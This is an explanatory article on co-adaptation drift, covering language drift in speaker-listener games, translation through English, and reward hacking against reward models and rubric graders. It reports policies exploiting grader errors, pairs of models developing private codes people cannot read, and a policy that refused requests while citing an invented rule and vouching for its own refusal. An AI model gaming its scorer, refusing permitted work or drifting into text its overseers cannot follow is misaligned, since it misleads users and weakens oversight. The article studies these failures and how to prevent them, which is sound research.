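# Co-adaptation drift: what happens to a policy trained against another model's judgments, and what prevents it

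## What is co-adaptation drift?

Co-adaptation drift is a failure that can occur when one AI model learns from another model's responses instead of from people or checkable facts. Over many rounds of training, the first model learns to produce whatever raises its score with the second. Its behaviour can then move away from what people understand or value, even while its score holds steady or rises. Sometimes the two models develop a code that works only between them, and sometimes the first model fills its answers with material that the second overrates.

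Several research fields have their own names for the problem. People who train models to talk to one another call it language drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, attribute it to "co-adaptation and overspecialization". People who train chatbots on learned scores call it over-optimisation or reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

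A milder, related problem appeared in a public product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic in the company's chatbots to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In about three quarters of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The habit then spread to conversations where nobody had selected that personality. OpenAI did not explain what produced the signal, so this may or may not be a case of one model training another, but it follows the same pattern, in which a small bias in the score becomes a visible habit in the product.

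Developers now use model-given scores for medical and scientific answers, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the reliability of the scoring model a first-order concern. If the scores are misleading, people may rely on answers that only look good to the scoring model. Loss of legibility also matters, whatever causes it. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that people read a model's written reasoning to work out what it intends and what it will do next, which they cannot do if they cannot follow the text.

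### Policy, reward and judge

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next piece across an enormous body of writing. A model that has only been pretrained does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, continuing an opening about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to write about a senator, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties.

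Developers therefore train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible output. In each round, the policy samples a batch of outputs, and each output gets a numerical score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour) to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

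This loop works the same way wherever the reward comes from. In Lambert's introductory example, a thermostat earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, which a thermometer can measure. A few lines of code can check a sum with a known answer. No such check exists for advice to a worried patient, and human graders are too slow. Even a small experiment in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used 300 rounds of 256 answers per training run, or 76,800 answers to grade, and the project had dozens of runs. So developers let a second model supply the reward. That model is the judge, even if what it does doesn't look like judging.

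The oldest kind of judge in this literature is a listener. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), the policy sees two pictures and describes one of them. The listener reads the description and picks a picture. The policy's reward is 1 if the pick is correct and −1 if it is wrong. A dialogue partner works in a similar way over several turns. The two models bargain or book a table, and the policy's reward depends on the outcome of the conversation, and so on what the partner said and did.

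A reward model only scores answers. To build one, developers ask people which of two answers is better, then train a model to reproduce those preferences as a single number for any new answer. A language-model grader, with or without that training, reads written instructions and then the answer, and returns a verdict. Many graders now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. If a rubric gives 3 points for the right dose and 2 for a warning about side effects, and the grader finds only the dose, the reward is 3/5, or 0.6.

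All four judges share a weakness. The reward records how one model responded, which is only a stand-in for how people would respond.

Judges also differ in whether they change during the policy's training. A frozen judge keeps the same weights, so only the policy adapts. A co-trained judge is also updated, so each can adapt to the other. Lazaridou and colleagues tried both. They trained one listener alongside the speaker, and trained another to respond to human-written captions before freezing it. Co-training is common in self-play, where a model interacts with copies of itself or with a partner that learns beside it. Reward models and graders usually stay frozen for the length of a run.

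### Three kinds of drift

Drift in language takes three forms, under a classification that comes from the picture game. Invented examples show the difference.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. A policy that once wrote "The red car is on the left" now writes "car car red left left". People notice this at once, and any program that measures how probable a sentence is in ordinary English can detect it.

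Semantic drift is the loss of words' ordinary meanings. For example, the policy describes a picture of a dog on a sofa as "The dog is asleep on the piano" because "piano" has come to mean "sofa". The sentence is grammatical, so you can find the error only by checking it against the picture.

In pragmatic drift, the policy's sentences remain grammatical and true, but the partner it trained with takes them to mean something a person would not. For example, the policy correctly remarks during a negotiation that "It is getting late", and the partner takes this as acceptance of the last offer. A human would take it as a comment about the time. This is the hardest kind of drift to catch automatically, because nothing in the sentence is wrong and a check would have to know how a person would interpret it.

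When the judge is a grader, drift can occur without the two models sharing a private meaning. Lyu and colleagues list judges that mark a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A policy that drifts toward such strings is exploiting an error in the grading.

### The gap between judge and outside evaluator

The training reward can rise whether or not drift is under way, so a rising reward is not evidence against drift. The usual test compares the policy's scores on the same task from its training judge and from an outside evaluator, a person or model that took no part in the training. A gap between the two scores that widens during training is the sign of drift.

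For example, Lazaridou and colleagues had speakers describe one of two similar pictures, first to the listener each had trained with and then to people. A listener guessing at random would pick the right picture half the time.

| Speaker | Success with training listener | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption writer, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| Same kind of model after plain reward training | 0.82 | 0.62 | +0.20 |
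| Speaker that learns to choose among ready-made captions | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.03 |

Reward training helped both speakers when judged by the training listener alone. With people, the difference between the two speakers was immediately clear. People did considerably worse with the speaker in the middle row than with a model that had never received a reward.

When human evaluators are too expensive, a second model can take their place. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other only for evaluation. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the policy's scores from the two models broadly rose together, but after that the gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*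 (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three strong models from different companies as the outside evaluator. The panel grades the same answers against the same rubric as the training judge, so any gap between their scores must come from how the training judge interprets the rubric.

A judge makes mistakes before the policy has had any chance to adapt to them, so the initial gap has to be subtracted from any gap measured later. Lyu and colleagues count a loophole as exploited only when accepted wrong answers of that type rise at least five percentage points above their initial share in two successive checks. If the outside score stays flat while the training reward climbs, the extra training was wasted, and if the outside score falls, the training did damage.

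A narrow gap is weaker evidence than a wide one, because the outside evaluator may share the judge's blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong graders with a rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong graders without one preferred the model from before training. Everyone who used the rubric had missed what it left out. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule to justify this, and then vouch for its own refusal. These answers scored well with both the training judge and the more capable model used as the outside check. Human readers are a better test when one can afford them, and an exact check of the answer is the next best option.

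### KL divergence

Researchers also want to know how far a policy has moved, quite apart from whether anyone likes the result. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two sets of probabilities. In words: take each possible output, ask how many times likelier it has become, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the outputs the new policy actually produces. For a new policy $P$ and a starting model $Q$,

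$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a model can give only two replies, "Yes" and "Certainly!". Before training it gives each half the time. After training it says "Certainly!" nine times in ten. With natural logarithms the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53-0.16=0.37.$$

The measure is zero for two identical policies. It is also asymmetric, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the same example gives 0.51, so careful writers avoid calling it a distance. It grows quickly when the policy adopts something the starting model rarely produced. If "Certainly!" had risen from 1 to 50 per cent, the result would be 1.61.

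Real models have too many possible outputs to sum over, so researchers estimate the divergence by sampling texts from the policy, computing the log-probability that each model gives them, and averaging the differences. The saved starting model is called the reference model. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, and this term is called the KL penalty.

KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, but not whether the change was for the better. If the model in the example had moved to "Yes" nine times in ten instead, the KL divergence would still be 0.37.

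Sullivan and Koller avoid this problem in theory by changing the point of comparison. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's language, averaged over prompts, so any increase is by definition a move away from how people write. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the probabilities of human language as a whole. The definition is therefore a tool for proofs, and measurement still has to rely on the gap.

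### Specialisation and forgetting

A policy that has changed a great deal may have become better at its task. The speaker in the last row of the table learned to pick captions that distinguish the target picture from the other one, which an ordinary caption writer has no reason to do. Its messages differ from the starting model's by any measure of distance, but people understood them better (0.86 against 0.78). This is useful specialisation, and a method for preventing drift that also prevented this change would defeat the purpose of the training.

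Forgetting is harder to separate from drift. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn a new task, even without a judge. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned street navigation by imitating worked examples that used compass directions, with no second model scoring anything. On a version of the task that used "left" and "right" instead, its accuracy at each step fell from 80.8 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

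Drift and forgetting overlap. Lu and colleagues suggest treating language drift as a forgetting problem, since the policy has to keep its knowledge of language while it learns to use language for a task. A policy that loses its grammar under reward training has arguably suffered both. The distinction still matters for diagnosis. Forgetting alone reduces ability on tasks outside the training, and the judge and an outside evaluator may still agree perfectly about the trained task. With drift, they disagree about the trained task itself, and the judge gives high scores to outputs that the outside evaluator does not rate highly.

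## Why does training against another model's judgments cause drift?

Drift has two separate causes. First, when two models learn together, many private codes earn the same reward as ordinary language, so the reward does nothing to keep them using ordinary language. Second, every judge makes mistakes, and training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the judge overrates them.

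### Equivalent codes

In a game with five objects and five words, the speaker sees one object and sends one word, and the listener guesses the object. Both get a point if the guess is right. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 codes that give each object its own word. English is one of them, but a speaker and listener who share any of the other 119 score just as well.

The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of situation in 1969, describing a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to. Either restaurant works if both choose it, and neither person gains by switching alone.

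Bullard, Kiela and colleagues make the same point about trained models in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021). If you shuffle the speaker's messages and adjust the listener to match, the pair's reward stays the same, but a speaker from one pair and a listener from a differently shuffled pair cannot communicate. Each training run is equally likely to reach any of these equivalent codes. In the five-word game, two pairs trained separately from scratch would share a code once in 120 times. On average, a listener borrowed from the other pair would get one object in five right, which is no better than guessing.

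That calculation assumes that the models start with no language. If they start with English, the stability Lewis described helps preserve it, because both models lose points if the speaker alone swaps two words. This protection weakens when there are more words than objects. With ten words for the same five objects, there are 30,240 one-to-one codes, each of which leaves five words unused. The speaker can occasionally try an unused word and lose little reward, and if the listener happens to guess right, the reward strengthens the new usage. A language model can combine tens of thousands of different word pieces, so almost all its possible messages are unused in this sense. Where the listener still guesses wrong, any change that corrects the guess raises the reward, whether or not the result is good English.

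Drift can occur even when the policy's sentences are fluent and truthful. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker that chose among captions with a listener that was also learning. The two still formed their own conventions, and people in the listener's role did significantly worse than the trained listener.

### Selection on error

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, and the errors average zero across all answers. The top-scoring answers will still be overrated on average, because choosing high scores favors positive errors as well as quality.

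Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the size of this effect. In its simplest form, quality varies between candidates with standard deviation $s$, the errors have standard deviation $e$, and both follow independent normal distributions. The best-scoring of $K$ candidates is then overrated, on average, by

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

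where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen). With $s=e=1$, the judge overrates the best of four by 0.73 and the best of sixteen by 1.25. True quality rises by the same amounts in this case, so selection still helps, but half of the apparent improvement is error.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept any rewrite that scored better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The scores came from test questions rather than another model's judgments, but selecting by a noisy score has the same effect in both cases.

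Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so a judge's consistent errors affect the policy more than its random ones. If a judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones at random, right answers earn an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The policy learns more slowly, but it still learns to prefer right answers. If the judge instead accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to earn reward by including that word.

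Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. In one of those studies, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test, against 76 per cent with correct rewards. In another, on simple arithmetic tasks, the experimenters made the checker wrongly reward the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6 per cent instead of 85.6 per cent. Random errors can also do serious harm, and a different model collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed.

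The judge's error also causes drift only if the policy sometimes writes the text that the judge overrates. Lyu and colleagues point out that training can reinforce only what the policy already produces.

### Splitting the loss in two

*Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which a speaker describes an object and a listener tries to reconstruct it. The paper separates how much the speaker's messages convey from how well the listener interprets them.

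- $X$ is the object, and $p(x)$ is the probability that the game presents object $x$.
- $M$ is the message, and $\pi(m\mid x)$ is the probability that the speaker sends message $m$ when it sees $x$.
- $\rho(x\mid m)$ is the probability that the listener gives to object $x$ when it receives $m$.
- $q(x\mid m)$ is the speaker's posterior, the probability that the object really was $x$ given that the speaker sent $m$.

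The posterior follows from the speaker's habits by Bayes' rule:

$$q(x\mid m)=\frac{p(x)\,\pi(m\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,\pi(m\mid x')}.$$

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. Here it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the right object,

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\rho(X\mid M)\big],$$

and both models try to make it small. To split it, add and subtract $\log q$ for each object and message:

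$$-\log\rho(x\mid m)=-\log q(x\mid m)+\log\frac{q(x\mid m)}{\rho(x\mid m)}.$$

We average both sides over the objects and messages that occur in play. The first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy $H(X\mid M)$, which is the uncertainty about the object that remains for someone who knows the message and perfectly knows the speaker's habits.

For the second part, hold the message $m$ fixed. The objects behind that message occur with probabilities $q(x\mid m)$, so the average is $\sum_x q(x\mid m)\log\frac{q(x\mid m)}{\rho(x\mid m)}$, which is a KL divergence. Averaging over messages then gives

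$$L=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid M)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid M)\big)\big]}_{\text{co-adaptation term}}.$$

The information term is zero when each message refers to only one object, and the co-adaptation term is zero when the listener interprets every message exactly as the speaker uses it.

In a simple example, a speaker names one of two equally likely objects, a cup or a key, and always says "key" for the cup and "cup" for the key. Each word identifies one object, so the information term is zero. A listener that has adapted to this speaker gives the right object a probability of 0.9. The posterior gives it 1, so the co-adaptation term is $\ln(1/0.9)=0.105$ nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural ones). A person who takes the words in their ordinary sense gives the right object a probability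 of only 0.1 and has a loss of $\ln(1/0.1)=2.30$ nats. Ignoring the words and giving each object a probability of 0.5 would reduce that loss to 0.69 nats.

The training loss includes only the 0.105, not the person's 2.30. Likewise, in the five-word game, the information term is zero for all 120 codes, and the co-adaptation term reaches zero for any code the listener has learned.

The formula also shows that the two models learn different things from the same loss. The listener's probabilities appear only in the co-adaptation term, so the listener can only learn to interpret the speaker, while the speaker can reduce both terms. If the listener were always perfectly up to date, the co-adaptation term would be zero and the speaker would only have to avoid ambiguity.

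### Fitting a partner and overfitting one

In the main experiment by Rita and colleagues, objects had six attributes, each with ten possible values, which makes a million possible objects. The models trained on 4,000 of them. Both models started with no language, so the experiment tests whether a new language extends to new objects, not whether models forget English.

The speaker and listener reconstructed more than 99 per cent of the training data. The information term fell to zero for both training and unseen objects, but the co-adaptation term kept falling only on the training objects and rose on the unseen ones. The speaker's messages about new objects were therefore unambiguous, but the listener decoded them incorrectly. The pair had overfitted, learning the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of patterns that hold more widely.

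Rita and colleagues then changed how the listener learned. After each update to the speaker, they trained a new listener from scratch and stopped when it did best on a separate set of objects, a technique called early stopping. To compare the resulting languages fairly, they taught each one to a new listener and measured the share of attributes it got right on unseen objects.

| How the speaker's partner learned | Attributes right on unseen objects |
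|---|---|
| Continuously, alongside the speaker | 0.58 |
| Continuously, with a penalty on large weights | 0.72 |
| From scratch each time, with early stopping | 0.95 |

A fresh listener did the reading in every row, so the low score in the first row reflects a fault in the language itself, caused by the original listener's overfitting. Penalizing the speaker's weights instead barely helped (0.62), which suggests the listener was the main problem. More data also helped. In a version of the game with photographs of faces, the continuously trained listener produced a score of 0.94 with the full training set and 0.39 with a hundredth of it, while the early-stopped listener produced 0.97 and 0.69.

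A speaker benefits from adapting to its listener, but problems arise when it overfits to that listener. Rita and colleagues gradually removed the co-adaptation term from the speaker's loss while the listener kept learning as before. Removing the term completely lowered generalisation by about 15 points. This is probably because a listener that is still learning does best with a language that is easy to learn, so a speaker whose loss depends on the listener's success has to develop a more regular one.

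### The probe listener

Calculating the speaker's posterior exactly requires summing over every possible object, which is impractical, so Rita and colleagues estimate it with a "probe listener". They freeze the speaker and its partner, then train a new listener from scratch on the speaker's messages until it stops improving. The new listener's loss is an estimate of the information term. Subtracting it from the original partner's loss gives an estimate of the co-adaptation term.

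When the test uses unseen objects, the probe has to train on objects from the whole range. If it trained only on the small test set, it would memorise that set and make the messages look clearer than they are.

The same subtraction works for any reader, including a person, whose guesses can be turned into probabilities. If the probe does well and people do badly, the messages still carry the information, but in a code that people don't know. If both do badly, the messages have probably lost the information. The probe alone cannot reveal drift, because it will learn a private code too. Each measurement also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training another model to convergence. Stopping that training too early makes the messages look more ambiguous than they are.

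### Frozen and co-trained listeners

With a frozen listener, $\rho$ is fixed and only the speaker can reduce the loss. For a given object $x$, the speaker's loss is an average over the messages it might send:

$$-\sum_m \pi(m\mid x)\log\rho(x\mid m).$$

A weighted average is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest item, so the ideal policy sends, for each object, whichever message makes this particular listener most confident of that object. If the listener learned from human descriptions, it will misinterpret a speaker that swaps "red" and "blue", so freezing it rules out most of the equivalent codes. But freezing also preserves the listener's errors, which the policy can find.

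*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) shows how severe this drift can be. Its speakers described one of three pictures of simple shapes to a frozen listener that had learned from accurate captions. In new games, a speaker limited to the 15 word pieces that occur in such captions succeeded 90 per cent of the time with its training listener and 80 per cent with a listener it had not trained with. A speaker that could use about 51,000 word pieces succeeded 94 per cent of the time with its training listener but 36 per cent with the unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Only 1 per cent of the word pieces it used belonged to the captions' vocabulary.

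The frozen listener was highly confident about strings unlike anything in its training, when it should have been uncertain, and the second speaker had learned to send those strings. A private language can therefore develop with only one learner, if the judge makes confident errors and the policy has enough freedom to produce the outputs that trigger them.

A frozen judge's error rate can also change, because it depends on what the policy gives the judge to grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's.

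Each update to a co-trained listener lowers the co-adaptation term by bringing $\rho$ closer to $q$, so the listener's interpretation moves towards whatever the speaker currently means. If the speaker swaps "cup" and "key", a co-trained listener would learn the swap, whereas a frozen listener that knew English would penalise it. If a speaker consistently uses some meaningless string for a red circle, "red circle" becomes the correct reading of that string under the loss. No part of the loss measures how people use words, so the models retain human usage only through their starting weights or through human data that the developers add.

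### Judges of quality

The decomposition applies when the listener must recover an object and both models have the same reward. Rita and colleagues extend it to other shared rewards, such as one for picking the right picture from a set. If the speaker and listener have different rewards, as in bargaining, the decomposition gains a third term, which they call alignment bias. This is the gap between the listener that would maximize the speaker's reward and the listener that maximizes its own. It could outweigh the other two terms in a competitive game, but Rita and colleagues leave its theory to future work.

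A reward model that scores an essay is outside the decomposition altogether. There is no object to recover, so there is no posterior to compare with the judge's reading and no way to train a probe. Selection on error still applies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the score as a weighted sum of true acceptability $a$ and a spurious part $s$:

$$r=\alpha a+(1-\alpha)s.$$

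An invented example with $\alpha=0.5$ shows what can go wrong.

| Output | Share at the start | True part $a$ | Spurious part $s$ | Score $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Poor answer | 49% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Flattering nonsense | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the starting policy's outputs, the judge's score has a correlation of about 0.95 with true acceptability, so the judge would pass most audits. But a policy that maximises the score produces only flattering nonsense. The average score doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, while average acceptability falls from 0.5 to zero.

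*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a score that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, with the result that the true reward ends up lower than it was at the start. In its traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but a policy that optimises speed does worse on the true objective than human drivers do.

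Harder selection can keep improving true quality even when the judge overrates some answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves this for errors that are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. The result can fail if errors depend on quality, even if they average zero at every level of quality. In the paper's example, the judge makes errors only about middling answers. Nearly all the highest-scoring answers are then middling ones with a large error in their favor, because these are far more common than outstanding answers.

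The reward models examined in that paper did have light-tailed errors, yet Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers quality. The paper suggests this happens because the features that earn an undeserved high score are often ones that people dislike. It doesn't explain why that would be the case.

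## What happens to a language when speaker and listener learn together?

Two models that start without a language and learn to communicate usually invent a code that only they understand. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had one model question another about an object that only the second could see. Each object had one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, and the questioner had two rounds to work out two of those attributes. When both models had 64 symbols to choose from, they solved every object they trained on. But the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent symbols that identified the whole object, so the models got only 25.6 per cent right on objects they had not trained on. With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, they got 38.5 per cent right. They reached 74.4 per cent only after Kottur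 and colleagues cut the answerer to 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. A given answer to the colour question then always meant the same colour.

Models that have already learned English start with a code that people share. Two experiments tested whether they keep it.

### Translating through English

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) turns translation into a game for two models. One translates a French sentence into English, and the other, which sees only the English, translates that into German. Neither model sees a correct English version during the game, so English serves only to pass the sentence between them.

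Both models first learned translation from transcripts of talks. For the game, Lee and colleagues switched to 30,000 pictures, each with a caption in French, English and German, and set aside the English captions for scoring. The English writer's reward was the log-probability that the German writer assigned to the correct German caption. The German writer was a co-trained judge because it was learning to raise the same log-probability.

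The scores are in BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation that runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a human reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a deduction for translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "a child sitting on a rock" and the model writes "a punk sitting on a rock". Five of the six words match, three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three runs of four, so

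$$\text{BLEU}=100\times\left(\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac24\cdot\tfrac13\right)^{1/4}\approx 54.$$

"A kid perched on a boulder" would score zero on the same formula, since it shares no triple with the reference. A low BLEU score therefore shows that the wording has changed, but one has to read the sentences to tell whether the meaning has too.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
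| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English writer fixed, German writer trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, no anchor | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, picture reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both trained, language-model reward (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both trained, language-model reward (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both trained, Wikipedia language model and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |
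| Both trained, caption language model and pictures | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Joint training without an anchor raised the German score by about 8 points and cut the English score by about 15. Most of the German gain came from training on captions rather than from drift. The German writer had previously been trained on talks, and training it on captions while the English stayed unchanged raised its score from 16.30 to 22.37. Training the English writer as well added only 2.14 points.

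The English visibly deteriorated. Lee and colleagues had to limit each message to the length of the French sentence because the English writer tended to keep repeating the same word. Even with that limit, a caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" several more times. The German writer still produced "mann" ("man") from this message, although the English had lost the word.

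One trained model had also started to write "punk" for "child". It did this in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child", and the German writer translated "punk" as "kind", the German for "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the models must have acquired the new meaning during the game. This is a clear case of semantic drift, and it did not hurt the pair's performance in the game.

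### Why fluency alone does not preserve meaning

Lee and colleagues tested two anchors, separately and together. A language model trained on ordinary English scored how probable each message was as English. A second model, trained to match captions with pictures, scored how well the message fitted the picture behind the French caption. With both anchors, the English writer's reward was

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid\text{English})+\beta_1\log p_{LM}(\text{English})+\beta_2\log p_G(\text{picture}\mid\text{English}),$$

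where $p_B$ comes from the German writer, $p_{LM}$ from the language model and $p_G$ from the picture matcher, and the two $\beta$s set the weight of each anchor.

The language-model term depends only on the English message, so "democracy is a political system" gets the same high reward for fluency even if the French was about elephants. Only the German term ties the message to the French, and the German writer can adapt to a wrong English word. A pair can therefore score well on both terms with fluent English in which some words have changed their meaning.

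The words that the English writer recovered fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues checked how often the writer produced a word of a given type when the English reference from the talks contained that word.

| Type of word | No anchor | Language model | Language model and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Articles and similar words | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Nouns | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
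| Verbs | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Adjectives | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The language-model reward restored the small grammatical words, but it did almost nothing for nouns and verbs and made adjectives worse. The man's black jacket became "a jacket", and the sentence ended with stray quotation marks because they are common in the text that language models learn from. Adding the picture reward restored "black". Swaps like "punk" still occurred occasionally with the language-model reward alone, but Lee and colleagues found none after adding the picture reward.

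Pictures alone gave an English BLEU score of only 14.20, though broken grammar lowers BLEU even where the content survives. Adding pictures to a language model raised the English score by between 1.1 and 2.0 points, depending on the language model's training data. That is less than the 3.4 points gained by replacing a language model trained on Wikipedia with one trained on captions. Lee and colleagues report that the picture effect is statistically significant, but their test compares sentences from one run of each kind, and the English scores of repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 1.9 points.

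Every anchored pair did better at the task, with a higher German score, than the pair that was free to drift. Lee and colleagues suggest that the anchors help by narrowing the range of languages the models have to search. On this evidence, the drifted English was a worse code even for the two models that developed it, and training reached it only because nothing in the reward favoured a better one.

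Lu and colleagues later used the same game to test seeded iterated learning, in which a model repeatedly imitates a briefly trained copy of itself.

### The picture game with human listeners

BLEU compares a message with a reference but doesn't test whether anyone can use the message. Lazaridou and colleagues tested that with people. Their pictures were cartoon scenes, mostly of two children called Mike and Jenny, and the results below come from pairs of similar pictures. Each speaker first played with the listener it had trained with. It then played with people, who gave 400 answers per speaker, and with a frozen listener that had no part in this round of training.

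| Speaker | Training partner | Frozen listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code learned from nothing | 0.98 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Caption writer, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned on reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned on reward with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reward and captions together, captions at weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reward and captions together, captions at weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
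| Product-of-experts reranker, no caption term | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Product-of-experts reranker, with caption term | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The code learned from scratch scored highest with its partner, so anyone choosing a speaker by training reward would have picked it, but it scored lowest with people, who did no better than chance.

Fine-tuning on the reward alone destroyed the caption writer's grammar. One message read "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With a KL penalty, the sentences were mostly grammatical again, though they didn't always describe the picture correctly. Success with people rose from 0.62 to 0.69, still well below the 0.78 that the caption writer achieved before any reward training.

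In multi-task training, the speaker keeps training on human captions while it learns from the reward. It did very well with its partner (0.94) and poorly with people (0.71). Giving the captions ten times the weight made the messages much more like ordinary English, raising their average log-probability under a separate language model from −18.1 to −10.7, compared with −8.6 for the original caption writer. People's success did not improve. As in the translation game, messages can become more fluent without becoming easier to use correctly.

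### Choosing among ready-made captions

In the rerankers, by contrast, the caption writer's weights stay frozen. It proposes 20 captions for the target picture, and a small additional model learns from the reward which one to send. So the reward cannot change how the captions are written, only which one the listener sees.

Lazaridou and colleagues tried two ways of choosing. Write $s$ for a caption, $t$ for the target, $u$ for the two pictures together, and $c(s)$ for the caption writer's own probability for the caption. The product-of-experts reranker chooses with probability

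$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto f(s\mid u,t)\;c(s)^{\lambda},$$

where $f$ is a score learned from the reward and $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, depending on whether the caption writer's preference counts. The noisy-channel reranker chooses with probability

$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto \ell(t\mid s,u)\;c(s),$$

where $\ell$ is a learned estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the caption.

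In an invented example, both pictures show Jenny by a fire, but only the target has a bear in it. The caption writer gives "Jenny sits by a fire" a probability of 0.6 and "a bear is scaring Jenny" 0.4. A listener would have to guess after the caption about the fire, so $\ell$ is 0.5, while for the caption about the bear it is 0.95. The products are 0.30 and 0.38, so the reranker puts the caption about the bear first.

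The noisy-channel reranker did better with people than any other speaker that wrote its own captions. The product-of-experts reranker reached 0.81 at best, and its partner did noticeably better than people did. The difference may come from how each one processes the pictures. The noisy-channel reranker compares a caption with each picture separately, so its choice has to depend on which picture the words fit better. The product-of-experts reranker first combines both pictures into a single representation, which makes it easier to associate a caption with some arbitrary feature of the pair. Lazaridou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

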